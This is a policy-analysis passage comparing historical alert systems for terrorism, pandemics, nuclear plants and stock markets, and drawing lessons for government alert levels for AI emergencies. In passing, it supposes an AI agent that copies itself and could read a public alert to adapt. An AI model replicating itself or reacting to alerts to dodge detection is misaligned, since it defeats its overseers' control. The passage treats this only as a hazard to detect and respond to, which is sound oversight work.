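An alert that frightens off attackers causes the same loss of trust as a false alarm, because the public sees only that nothing happened. Officials could seldom prove that an alert had prevented an attack. The White House did mention disrupted operations when it lowered the level in September 2002, but Shapiro and Cohen found no alert that ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell.

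Confusion about the actions made matters worse. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what different agencies would do at red. In one case, a large city and a neighbouring state were unaware of each other's plans. The city planned to evacuate its people into the state, whose plan for red included closing its highways.

Shapiro and Cohen proposed to keep the colours but attach only cheap, sensible steps to them, such as updating phone numbers. More expensive measures would form a separate menu, from which the White House could request, for example, "orange, with measures A and C, for this region". Federal officials would negotiate the menu in advance with states and companies, including what kind of intelligence justified each measure. A chemical company asked to carry out measure C would then know roughly how strong the evidence was without seeing it. The proposal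 depends on companies carrying out the measures they agreed to, which the federal government still could not have forced them to do.

### The search for a way down

In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, a panel led by a former White House adviser and a former FBI director, reviewed the scheme. Its members split evenly on whether to keep the colours. They agreed that the public had lost confidence in the scheme, but that it had succeeded as a planning tool, because thousands of police forces, fire departments and companies had by then worked out, several years late, what they would do at each level.

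The panel's best idea was that any raised alert should drop back after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. The panel also wanted three levels instead of five, and a public explanation after each alert of what had happened to the threat.

When the panel presented its findings, a member of the department's advisory council who headed a firefighters' union said that New York and Washington had been at "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman replied that most of the country was still at yellow, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009). Both were partly right, since New York City had kept its own level at orange while the national level was yellow. The public was unlikely to know the level if the government's own advisers were unsure of it.

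### Notices with end dates

In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. When officials learn of a credible threat, they can issue an "elevated" alert, or an "imminent" one if the threat is also specific and about to happen. Each alert describes the danger, advises people what to do and expires on a set date unless officials extend it.

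The new system avoided a permanent alert because it hardly ever issued alerts. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, found that it had issued none since its launch, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. In December 2015 the department added a third, milder type of notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. By mid-2025 it had issued many bulletins but no elevated or imminent alert.

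Bulletins brought back some of the vagueness of the colours. In January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, the department warned of a heightened threat from people angry about the presidential transition but had no information about a specific, credible plot, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues a National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) bulletin* (2021). That bulletin expired at the end of April. Another came two weeks later, and more followed until November 2023. Each had an end date, but together they kept the country under a warning for almost three years. A bulletin issued in June 2025, after American air strikes on Iran, did lapse on schedule in September.

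An end date therefore requires officials to review a warning but not to drop it. A stricter rule would let them renew it only if they could cite new evidence.

### Britain's two scales

Britain rates the threat and the response separately. Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which brings together staff from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, set the national threat level without needing ministers' approval. There are five levels:

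- Low: an attack is highly unlikely.
- Moderate: an attack is possible but not likely.
- Substantial: an attack is likely.
- Severe: an attack is highly likely.
- Critical: an attack is highly likely in the near future.

These definitions describe only probability, which avoids the mixture that the American psychologists complained about. The people who protect a site choose its response level (normal, heightened or exceptional) based on the threat level, how vulnerable the site is and how much risk they are willing to accept. A rural tax office could stay at normal while a London railway station goes to exceptional.

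The government also kept the threat levels secret until August 2006. British officials told GAO in 2004 that publishing them could reveal intelligence sources and prompt terrorists to change their plans, and would worry people who could do nothing about the danger. The government still does not publish what individual sites do at each response level, so an attacker who sees the threat level rise cannot look up what security measures a site will take.

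The separation leaves each decision to the people who know most about it, such as analysts for the terrorists' plans and station managers for their stations. It also protects the rating from the kind of pressure that officials described in Washington in 2003, because an analyst who thinks an attack is imminent can say so without closing any buildings. France's Vigipirate plan instead attaches required measures to each level, such as replacing litter bins with transparent plastic bags. A government can do this when it has direct authority over the police and public buildings.

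A serious weakness of the British arrangement is that a site can ignore the threat level. When a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017, the national level had been at severe for almost three years. It was publicly known that an attack somewhere was highly likely, but no law required the venue to prepare for one. The public inquiry found that those responsible for security at the arena had missed several chances to stop the attack or reduce the harm. In 2025 Parliament passed a law that will require larger venues to plan for an attack whatever the threat level.

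The day after the bombing, the analysts raised the level to critical, and ministers separately sent soldiers to guard important sites so that armed police could go elsewhere. The level came back down to severe four days later. Ministers could respond quickly without an automatic link between the alert level and the deployment because they already had a plan for the troops and were following events closely. They may be less prepared and less attentive when a warning comes before any attack.

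### What carries over to AI

A government with AI alert levels would depend on developers, cloud companies and hospitals, much as the US government depended on states and businesses. Shapiro and Cohen's menu would suit it well. For example, Level 3 alone might mean only that everybody checks their contact lists and backup systems. "Level 3, with measure B, for this model" might mean that cloud companies search for unauthorised copies of the model. Officials could then raise the level on fairly weak evidence without suspending anything.

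The British division of labour would also work for AI alerts. Technical specialists could rate the danger, ministers could decide whether to ask for a suspension, and each hospital could decide how many extra staff it needed. After Manchester, though, it would be unwise to make every response optional. A few easy default actions, such as confirming that a backup works and reporting back within a day, would show whether anybody had acted on the warning.

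Terrorism was a more familiar danger than an AI emergency, and Washington's police knew without instructions that an orange alert called for more officers on the street. A hospital manager who hears that the AI alert is at level 3 has no such routine to follow, so the fall in crime on orange days is weak evidence that an AI alert level would change behaviour by itself. The notice would have to tell the manager which systems to check and what to look for.

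A terrorist can also read the published level and respond to it. Shapiro and Cohen describe how the group behind the 2002 Bali bombings first considered the American embassy in Jakarta, saw how well guarded it was and chose softer targets. Similarly, spies trying to steal an AI model's weights would learn from a public alert that somebody had noticed them, and a capable AI agent with internet access might read the alert too. A programming error that keeps starting new copies of an agent cannot react to a warning, so a government could publish an alert about it at once. The government could send a warning about the spies only to the developer.

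The largest difference between terrorism alerts and AI alerts is who holds the evidence. Intelligence agencies collect most of the information about terrorist plots, and the American dispute was about how much of it they should share. With AI, the developer often knows first, and the government may not hear for months, as happened in Australia after the Medicare breach. A developer that fears a suspension also has a reason to report late. An AI scheme therefore needs a legal duty to report, and some evidence from outsiders such as cloud companies, for its alert levels to be informative.

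After most terrorism alerts, nobody could show whether an attack had been coming. AI alerts are easier to check, because investigators with access to a developer's records and a cloud company's server logs can often establish whether a model was copying itself and how far it got. If the government publishes the findings after each alert, including false alarms, people can use them to judge the next alert instead of relying on the government's word.

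## What happened when pandemic phases triggered national plans?

Outsiders can check a pandemic alert more easily than a terrorism warning, because laboratories can confirm that a virus is new and doctors can count patients. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale based on such evidence, and many countries had written national plans around it. When a new influenza virus appeared that spring, the scale tracked its spread fairly well, but it also triggered plans designed for a much deadlier disease.

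### Six phases, three sets of actions

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness and response* (2009) defined each phase by what investigators had verified about a new influenza virus. WHO divides the world into six regions.

| Phase | What investigators have verified | Main action for affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals has infected people | Write and practise plans |
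| 2 | An animal virus has infected people | Same as Phase 1 |
| 3 | The virus has caused scattered cases or small clusters, but does not spread well enough between people to sustain outbreaks | Same as Phase 1 |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | Try to contain it at its source |
| 5 | It has caused sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one region | Carry out the national pandemic plan |
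| 6 | It has also done so in at least one country in another region | Same as Phase 5 |

The scale also had a step-down rule, under which a "post-pandemic period" would begin once influenza had returned to its usual seasonal level in most countries with adequate monitoring.

Affected countries had only three different jobs across the six phases, so several moves between phases didn't change what they had to do. The line between Phases 5 and 6 also depended on WHO's regional boundaries. Outbreaks in ten countries in the Americas would count as Phase 5, but outbreaks in two of those countries and one European country would count as Phase 6.

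Severity did not affect the phase. One reason to leave it out is that early figures can overstate it, because doctors see the sickest patients first. If 10 of the first 100 hospital patients die, the disease appears to kill 10% of the people it infects, but the true figure is 0.1% if another 9,900 people caught it and recovered at home. WHO planned to rate severity separately, as mild, intermediate or severe, and advised caution in tying national measures directly to that global rating.

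The guidance described the phases as a planning tool that corresponded only loosely to risk, but it also listed carrying out the national plan as the main action at Phases 5 and 6, whatever the severity. In its 2005 plan, WHO had encouraged the same link by asking governments to write their plans in line with the phases, which it expected to make everyone's actions more predictable.

### From Phase 3 to Phase 6 in seven weeks

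By 6 April 2009, an outbreak of respiratory illness in La Gloria, a Mexican farming community of about 2,600 people, had reached 444 cases. Two children in southern California had meanwhile caught a type of influenza that local laboratories could not identify. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States confirmed that patients in Mexico and the Californian children had the same new virus, a form of H1N1. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an independent review committee chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, sets out what happened next:

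- 25 April: WHO's Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, agrees that an international emergency is under way but advises staying at Phase 3. WHO puts its revised phase definitions online the same day.
- 27 April: WHO moves to Phase 4. Canada, Spain and Britain have confirmed cases.
- 29 April: WHO moves to Phase 5, with 148 confirmed cases in nine countries.
- 11 June: WHO moves to Phase 6. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported 26,563 confirmed cases.
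- 10 August 2010: WHO declares the pandemic over.

Phase 4 called for containment, which meant surrounding the first outbreak with quarantine and antiviral drugs, but it was already too late for that when WHO declared the phase. Modellers had estimated that officials would have three weeks at most to contain an outbreak. By 27 April the virus was on two continents, so WHO advised countries to limit the harm instead. It sent the three million courses of an antiviral drug that it had stockpiled for containment to 72 countries to treat patients. An AI plan whose level 3 action is to find and delete every copy of an agent could fail in the same way, so it would need a second action in case the copies have already spread too far.

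The move to Phase 6 took much longer. By 18 May, Japan had 129 confirmed cases, Spain 103 and Britain 102, all outside the region where the pandemic began. The criterion required sustained outbreaks in the community, not just confirmed cases, but several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, also urged WHO to consider severity before raising the phase. Fineberg's committee concluded that WHO had held back until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. Even a trigger based on counting outbreaks therefore left room for argument about when the evidence was good enough.

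WHO tried publicly to separate spread from severity. Two days before it declared Phase 6, its influenza chief, Keiji Fukuda, told reporters that the phase would mean wider spread, not sicker patients. He acknowledged that people would naturally expect a higher number to mean more concern. When the Director-General, Margaret Chan, announced the highest phase on 11 June, she said that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully.

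Lowering the alert level was even slower. In June 2010 the Emergency Committee judged that the worst had probably passed in many parts of the world, but it kept Phase 6 in place to see what would happen during the Southern Hemisphere's winter.

### Plans and contracts for a deadlier virus

When the H1N1 pandemic began, 74% of countries had a pandemic plan. Most planning in the previous decade had focused on H5N1, a bird flu that kills about 60% of the people known to have caught it but seldom spreads between people. Planners preparing for H5N1 could reasonably assume that any virus that reached Phase 6 would kill huge numbers of people. H1N1, by contrast, spread within days, and most patients never needed a hospital.

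Some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements under which a declaration of Phase 6 would trigger costly vaccine orders. Britain had such agreements with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter. France, which had about 65 million people, ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010 and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Health authorities had expected everybody to need two doses, but trials showed that one was usually enough. Many people had also lost interest in the vaccine by the time it was plentiful.

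The governments were not necessarily wrong to order vaccine. They had to order in mid-2009, when the severity was still very uncertain, because waiting for certainty would have put them behind other buyers. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August, President Obama's science advisers published a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be about five times too high. Even so, children were seven times as likely to die as in an ordinary influenza season, and working-age adults twelve times as likely.

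The better remedy was a contract that let the government buy less if it turned out to need fewer doses. Britain's agreement with Baxter included a break clause, so the government could stop buying when the need fell, but it had to negotiate its way out of the GlaxoSmithKline order. A contract could also have had two triggers, one to reserve factory capacity and another, based on later evidence of severity, to commit to the full number of doses. WHO's guidance already treated the decision on when manufacturers should switch to pandemic vaccine as separate from any formal change of phase.

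Poorer countries had the opposite problem. Every country was supposed to carry out its plan at this phase, but many had no vaccine to do so. WHO eventually sent 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, but arguments over liability, import approvals and storage delayed the deliveries.

### Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

Before the outbreak, a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on spread. In May 2009, after a journalist pointed out the mismatch, WHO changed the page without publicly explaining why. Critics later concluded that WHO had loosened its definition so that it could declare a pandemic, and some suspected that it wanted to enrich vaccine companies whose contracts depended on Phase 6. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights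 body, accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

WHO replied that month that it had settled the new phase definitions in February 2009, after two years of consultation and before anyone knew of the virus. It said the web page had never been the official definition. Chan denied that commercial interests had influenced the decision.

Fineberg's committee examined internal documents, interviewed staff and company representatives, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. WHO's long wait before declaring Phase 6 also counts against the theory that it was trying to trigger contracts.

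But the committee blamed WHO for much of the suspicion. WHO had changed the web page quietly, which looked like a cover-up. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, which is reasonable for a panel that meets for a day but not for one that advises for over a year. When WHO published the names in August 2010, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but the public could not assess that judgment during the pandemic. A panel that rated AI dangers would face the same difficulty, since many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that develop them or own shares in those companies. Publishing members' interests when they are appointed would at least prevent a damaging discovery later.

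The committee also called the phases "needlessly complex", with more stages than there were different responses, and thought them more useful for planning than for running an emergency. It suggested three phases: baseline, alert and pandemic. It wanted WHO and governments to keep severity out of the definition of a pandemic, measure it separately with a small set of indicators, such as rates of hospital admission and death, and state how uncertain each estimate was.

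The committee recommended that health officials use the severity measures on every seasonal influenza epidemic, so that they would have years of practice before the next pandemic. An AI office could easily copy this by rating each minor incident it hears about, and learn which of its triggers are ambiguous while the stakes are low.

### Cutting the link in 2013

In June 2013, WHO replaced the 2009 guidance with an interim version that had four global phases:

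- Interpandemic: the period between pandemics.
- Alert: a new type of influenza has appeared in people.
- Pandemic: the new virus is spreading around the world.
- Transition: the global risk is falling and countries can start to stand down.

The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* (2013) summarised the larger change as the "uncoupling of national actions from global phases". Each government would now assess the risk in its own country and choose its measures to match. WHO's *Pandemic influenza risk management* (2018), a later edition, kept this approach. Under WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness*, a national plan should cover several scenarios, with measures that officials can scale up or down and start at different times in different parts of the country.

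This solves the main problem of 2009, because a government can accept that a pandemic has begun without buying vaccine for everyone. It also suits a virus that reaches countries at different times, such as Mexico in March and New Zealand in April. The disadvantage is that no measure starts in a country until its government decides to act, and a government that finds the measures burdensome can always find a reason to wait. The default actions described earlier are a compromise between the two designs, because each measure starts at its alert level unless a named person stops it.

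### An emergency with one step, then two

WHO has a second alarm, which covers any disease and is set out in law. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults an Emergency Committee, then issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and monitoring.

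Governments can ignore WHO's recommendations without penalty. In 2009, WHO advised against trade restrictions, but several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although there was no evidence that people could catch the virus from pork. Fineberg's committee considered the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the Regulations. A country that expects trade bans after a declaration also has a reason to hope WHO won't make one.

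From 2007, when the current Regulations took effect, until 2025, this alarm could only be on or off. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Emergency Committee met three times between October 2018 and June 2019 and each time advised against declaring an emergency, although the outbreak was plainly serious. WHO declared an emergency in July 2019.

The same difficulty arose with Covid-19. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the Emergency Committee split over whether to recommend a declaration. Its members complained that the choice was too restrictive and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. An independent panel requested by WHO's member states later found that many governments then waited to see what would happen, and called February 2020 a lost month. Many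 acted only after 11 March, when WHO's Director-General described Covid-19 as a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations.

An intermediate level would have addressed only one of the two causes of these delays. It would have given the divided committee something to agree on a week earlier. But the governments that did nothing in February had already received the highest alarm available, so a milder one would probably not have made them act.

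Countries agreed in June 2024 to add a level, but they put it above the existing emergency. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency, caused by a communicable disease, that meets four further conditions:

1. It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
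4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

High risk is enough to meet each of the first three conditions, so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals filled up. The second and third cover consequences, which the 2009 phases left out, so a virus that spread everywhere but caused only mild illness might never qualify. Negotiators dropped a proposed early alert below the emergency level, so officials who are worried but not yet convinced still have no formal step to take. Neither level deals with the origins of outbreaks. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, list the lack of "deep prevention", or stopping diseases from reaching people, among the main shortcomings of the earlier Regulations.

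The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, where the older rules still apply. WHO's resolution adopting the amendments recognised each country's right to reject them or enter reservations. The United States rejected them in July 2025, as HHS announced in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), and the governments of Italy and Israel said that month that they would too. WHO could therefore declare a pandemic emergency that had no legal meaning in the United States. An American refusal would weaken an international scale for AI far more, because many of the leading developers are in the United States.

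### New Zealand's four levels

WHO could only recommend measures, but governments could order them. During Covid-19, some governments used numbered levels to do this. New Zealand's Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, introduced four alert levels on 21 March 2020. The country started at Level 2 and reached Level 4 four days later.

| Level | Name | Typical measures in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare | Border controls, testing, contact tracing |
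| 2 | Reduce | Distancing, limits on gatherings |
| 3 | Restrict | People stay within a small household "bubble"; shops serve customers without contact |
| 4 | Lockdown | Everyone stays at home except for essential work, food, medical care and local exercise |

Unlike the American terrorism colours, these levels were tied to mostly compulsory measures, each with a public list of what people could and couldn't do. Someone who heard "Level 3" on the radio therefore knew whether to go to work the next morning.

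People largely complied. Google's location data showed that visits to shops, restaurants and leisure sites fell by about 90% in the first days of Level 4. New Zealand stopped the virus from spreading within the country and returned to Level 1 on 8 June 2020. When the virus reappeared that August, the country had gone 102 days without a known locally transmitted case.

New Zealand is a remote group of islands that had closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March, so the alert levels may not fully explain its success. Rachelle Binny and colleagues, who modelled the outbreak for the government, tested this by simulating different dates for each measure. They found that the timing of Level 4 mattered much more than that of the border measures, and that border measures alone would not have controlled the outbreak. The result depends on their model, but it fits the general point that strict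 measures work best while there are few cases.

New Zealand moved to Level 4 so quickly that officials announced it before the right legal order was in place. In August 2020 the High Court ruled that telling people to stay at home was necessary and reasonable, but that the government had no valid order requiring it for the first nine days. Governments that plan to order AI suspensions could avoid this problem by drafting the orders for each level in advance.

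New Zealand's government soon changed what its alert levels required. When the virus reappeared in Auckland in August 2020, the government put the city at Level 3 and the rest of the country at Level 2. Level 3 was too strict to keep for long, but Level 2 was too loose for a city with active cases, so the government moved Auckland to a version of Level 2 with tighter limits on gatherings, which people called "Level 2.5". It also added a rule that made masks compulsory on public transport at Level 2 and above.

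On 17 August 2021 the government put the whole country into Level 4 after finding one case. Most of the country left Level 4 within weeks, but the more infectious Delta variant kept spreading in Auckland, and in October ministers gave up the elimination strategy behind the levels. They split Level 3 into three steps to relax it gradually. In December they replaced the four levels with a "traffic light" system of red, orange and green, which relied on vaccination and allowed businesses to stay open to vaccinated customers even at red.

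A royal commission found in 2024 that elimination had worked well at first, but that the government should have prepared sooner to move on from it. The original levels were based on the assumption that strict measures would bring cases down to zero, after which people could move down the scale. They included no level for a country that had to live with the virus.

### England's tiers

England's first Covid alert system had little effect on policy. In May 2020 the British government introduced a five-level rating, set by the country's chief medical officers. The published plan associated Level 4 with keeping restrictions and Level 3 with gradually relaxing them. On 1 June, ministers relaxed restrictions in England while the rating was still at Level 4, and the medical officers did not lower it until 19 June. Britain deliberately separates its terrorism threat level from its response, but for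 Covid the government had told the public that the two were linked and then acted as if they weren't.

In October 2020, England adopted a second scheme that set restrictions by area. In Tier 1, gatherings were limited to six people and pubs had to close at 10 p.m. In Tier 2, different households couldn't meet indoors. In Tier 3, they couldn't meet in private gardens either, and pubs had to close unless they served meals.

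The government set no numerical threshold for moving an area up a tier, and Tier 3 threatened local jobs, so local leaders and ministers bargained over it. Greater Manchester's leaders negotiated for about ten days over financial support for closed businesses, while infections kept rising. The talks collapsed over a difference of £5 million, and the government imposed Tier 3 on 23 October. If the government had agreed compensation for each tier before assigning any area to it, the two sides could have discussed the virus instead. An AI scheme needs a similar agreement on who pays when the government asks a developer to suspend a model that other businesses depend on.

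The lower tiers also had little effect. Nicholas Davies and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated in 2021 that Tier 2 had reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, by about 2%, and Tier 3 by about 10%. Suppose the number was 1.3 before the restrictions:

Tier 2: 1.3 × 0.98 = 1.27

Tier 3: 1.3 × 0.90 = 1.17

An area could move up a tier, follow every rule and still see its cases rise if each infected person infected more than one other on average. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned on the day the government announced the tiers that the basic Tier 3 measures would not be enough. All of England went into lockdown on 5 November.

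Poor compliance with self-isolation rules also made things harder. Louise Smith and colleagues analysed 37 UK surveys from March 2020 to January 2021 and found that only about 43% of people with Covid symptoms said they had fully isolated. People under financial pressure were less likely to do so. From late September 2020, isolation was compulsory after a positive test, whatever the tier, so raising the tier did not help people who couldn't afford to miss work.

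When the lockdown ended on 2 December, the government brought back the three tiers with stricter rules. Restaurants and pubs in Tier 3, for example, could sell only takeaways. About 99% of the population was in Tier 2 or 3, so the scale hardly distinguished between places any more. Anyone who had learned the Tier 3 rules in October also had to learn them again, even though the tier had kept its name. A hospital that trains its staff on AI alert levels would face the same confusion unless the government clearly marked each new version.

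Then the Alpha variant appeared, which spread much more easily than earlier variants. The measures at each tier had been calibrated to the older virus, which Alpha was replacing. If a set of restrictions holds the reproduction number at 0.9 for the old virus, the number for a variant that is 50% more infectious will be 1.35 under the same restrictions. On 19 December the government announced a new Tier 4, close to a full lockdown, for London and much of south-east England from midnight. People crowded onto the last trains out of the capital that evening, and some may have taken the variant with them. On 4 January 2021, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a third national lockdown, which replaced the tiers.

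## Where do fixed levels with fixed actions work?

England's COVID-19 tiers stopped working when the virus changed and the measures at each tier stayed the same. Nuclear plants and stock exchanges have used fixed levels with fixed actions for decades, while volcano observatories have had more mixed results. Much of the difference comes from what staff can measure, how well they understand the hazard, and how easily they can reverse the action.

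### Counting barriers at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes every nuclear plant sort emergencies into four classes. NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines them:

| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety may be declining | Operators get ready and follow a set procedure |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by; outside authorities receive updates |
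| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Emergency centres open, monitoring teams go out, evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General Emergency | The reactor core is badly damaged or soon will be, and radioactive material may escape | Preset measures to protect the public |

Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed system that holds the cooling water, and the containment structure around both. The industry's trade association turned them into a counting rule in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012):

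- Alert: the fuel tubes or the cooling system have failed or may fail.
- Site Area Emergency: any two barriers have failed or may fail.
- General Emergency: two barriers have failed, and the third has failed or may fail.

Instruments show the state of each barrier. In a boiling water reactor, for example, if operators can't keep the water above the top of the fuel, the cooling system has failed as a barrier and the fuel tubes may fail next. That condition alone is enough to declare a Site Area Emergency.

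Triggers other than the barriers can also set the emergency level. A running plant that loses all AC power for more than 15 minutes declares a Site Area Emergency, because risk studies found that long blackouts are a major cause of core damage. Predicted radiation doses beyond the plant's boundary are another trigger. A release that could cause a dose above 1% of the federal guideline for protecting the public is an Alert, above 10% is a Site Area Emergency, and above 100% is a General Emergency.

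The rules also specify how to combine evidence, which the IST scale leaves unclear. The most serious condition determines the class. Four Unusual Event conditions and one Site Area Emergency condition make a Site Area Emergency, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* explains. Two Alert conditions make only an Alert. If staff cannot monitor a barrier, the plant's emergency director should consider treating it as potentially lost, so a failed instrument can raise the class. The director can also use judgment to declare an emergency when events fit a class but match none of the listed readings.

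Nuclear plant operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that the plant has passed a threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* forbids them to treat this time as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid a declaration. After declaring, they have 15 minutes to tell state and local agencies. Those agencies need equipment that can alert nearly everyone within about ten miles in roughly 15 more minutes. The plant must also tell the NRC within an hour of the declaration, according to the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR).

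### Three Mile Island and the top class

The four classes date from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. Nobody had agreed beforehand which radiation reading, taken where, should lead to which action. Two days into the accident, a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent. NRC officials had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, so they took the reading as confirmation. They recommended an evacuation, then withdrew the advice. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left the area.

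The NRC proposed new planning rules that December and discussed them in January 1980 at workshops with state and local officials, electricity companies and the public. Under the final rules, each plant must agree on its first set of triggers with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and review the triggers with those governments every year.

At a General Emergency, the plant recommends measures to protect the public, and state or local officials decide. Under 1996 guidance, plants were expected to recommend action in every General Emergency. The 2011 edition of NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* is more flexible, because not every General Emergency involves an early release of radiation. Its preferred response is a staged evacuation, in which the people closest to the plant leave first. If the accident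 is developing quickly and traffic is slow, staying indoors may protect people better.

The guidance drew on an NRC study of a hypothetical plant with about 80,000 people living within ten miles. One problem it considered was "shadow evacuation", in which people outside the danger area also leave and can delay those who need to get out. So even the best-understood scheme here fixes only the emergency class and the duty to recommend a protective measure, while the choice of measure depends on the accident.

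No American plant has declared a General Emergency, the top class, since the NRC adopted these rules, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC's review of Site Area Emergencies from 1980 to about 2011 found none that had required precautionary action such as closing schools. The record therefore shows that plants can classify smaller events and get staff ready, which is easy to reverse, but it doesn't show how well an evacuation would go.

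### What Fukushima showed

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactor cores melted. The plant's operator reported the loss of power within minutes, and about an hour later reported that it could not confirm that water was reaching two of the reactors. The plan had not allowed for such a large tsunami, but the triggers for these reports still worked because they depended on the loss of power and cooling, whatever the cause.

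The response went less well. The government took over two more hours to declare an emergency. Officials then ordered people within 2 kilometres to leave, and in less than a day extended the distance to 3, 10 and finally 20 kilometres. Local plans had covered only about 10 kilometres. Dozens of patients from one hospital and a nearby nursing home died during or soon after a badly organised evacuation.

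Missing instruments caused a separate mistake. A pool of used fuel at the plant held enough water to protect the fuel, but the NRC's chairman told Congress it had run dry, and the United States advised its citizens within 50 miles to leave. The NRC later ordered American plants to fit each pool with two water-level instruments that have independent power supplies, and the Nuclear Energy Institute added three triggers based on their readings.

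### Fifteen minutes without trading

American stock exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, after the crash of October 1987. The current rules, as the SEC (the US markets regulator) describes them, compare the S&P 500 share index with its previous close:

- A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% halts it for another 15 minutes.
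- A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

The first two trading halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. Nobody has to judge whether a fall is justified. The measurement is nearly perfect because the rule is about the index itself, but economists don't understand well why prices fall. Exchanges can tolerate this gap in understanding because a 15-minute halt does little harm and ends automatically.

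The market reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. The law firm Sidley (2020) notes that the breakers had halted the market only once before, in 1997. On 9 March the index hit the threshold just after the market opened, recovered slightly after the halt, then fell again to close even lower. Much the same happened on 12 and 16 March. On 18 March the halt came at midday, and the index closed more than 5% down.

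These lower closes don't prove that the halts failed, because the halts were meant to give investors time to think and find buyers, not to hold prices up. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges' study of the episode, concluded that the breakers had worked as intended. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's global association, also judged them effective after studying detailed trading data. Both groups represent the businesses that run the breakers, and neither could observe how the same four days would have gone without halts.

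Exchanges and regulators have also revised the thresholds. The circuit breakers did not trip during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to the stock exchange IEX (2020), the consensus was that a halt would have been better. Regulators then approved narrower thresholds and based them on the much broader S&P 500 instead of the 30-company Dow Jones index.

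### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A fall of 5% halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The market reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when it traded for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker that night.

One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before trading stopped. Suppose a fund must raise cash by evening to repay a loan. When the market is down 2%, the fund can wait for a better price. At 4.5%, it may soon be unable to sell, so it sells at once. The sale pushes prices closer to the threshold and gives the next fund the same reason to sell. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) had shown in theory that a breaker could make price swings worse in this way.

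*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". In the model, as prices approach the threshold, they swing more widely, trading surges and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's market data supported these predictions. The model also showed that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall.

China's design made the rush more likely. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market. In America, prices must fall another six points after the first halt, and that triggers only another short halt. But the breaker may not be wholly to blame, because a temporary ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, which gave traders another reason to sell. Wang, Kim and colleagues examined prices and traders' behaviour on both days and still judged the breaker a failure in *Unintended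 consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*.

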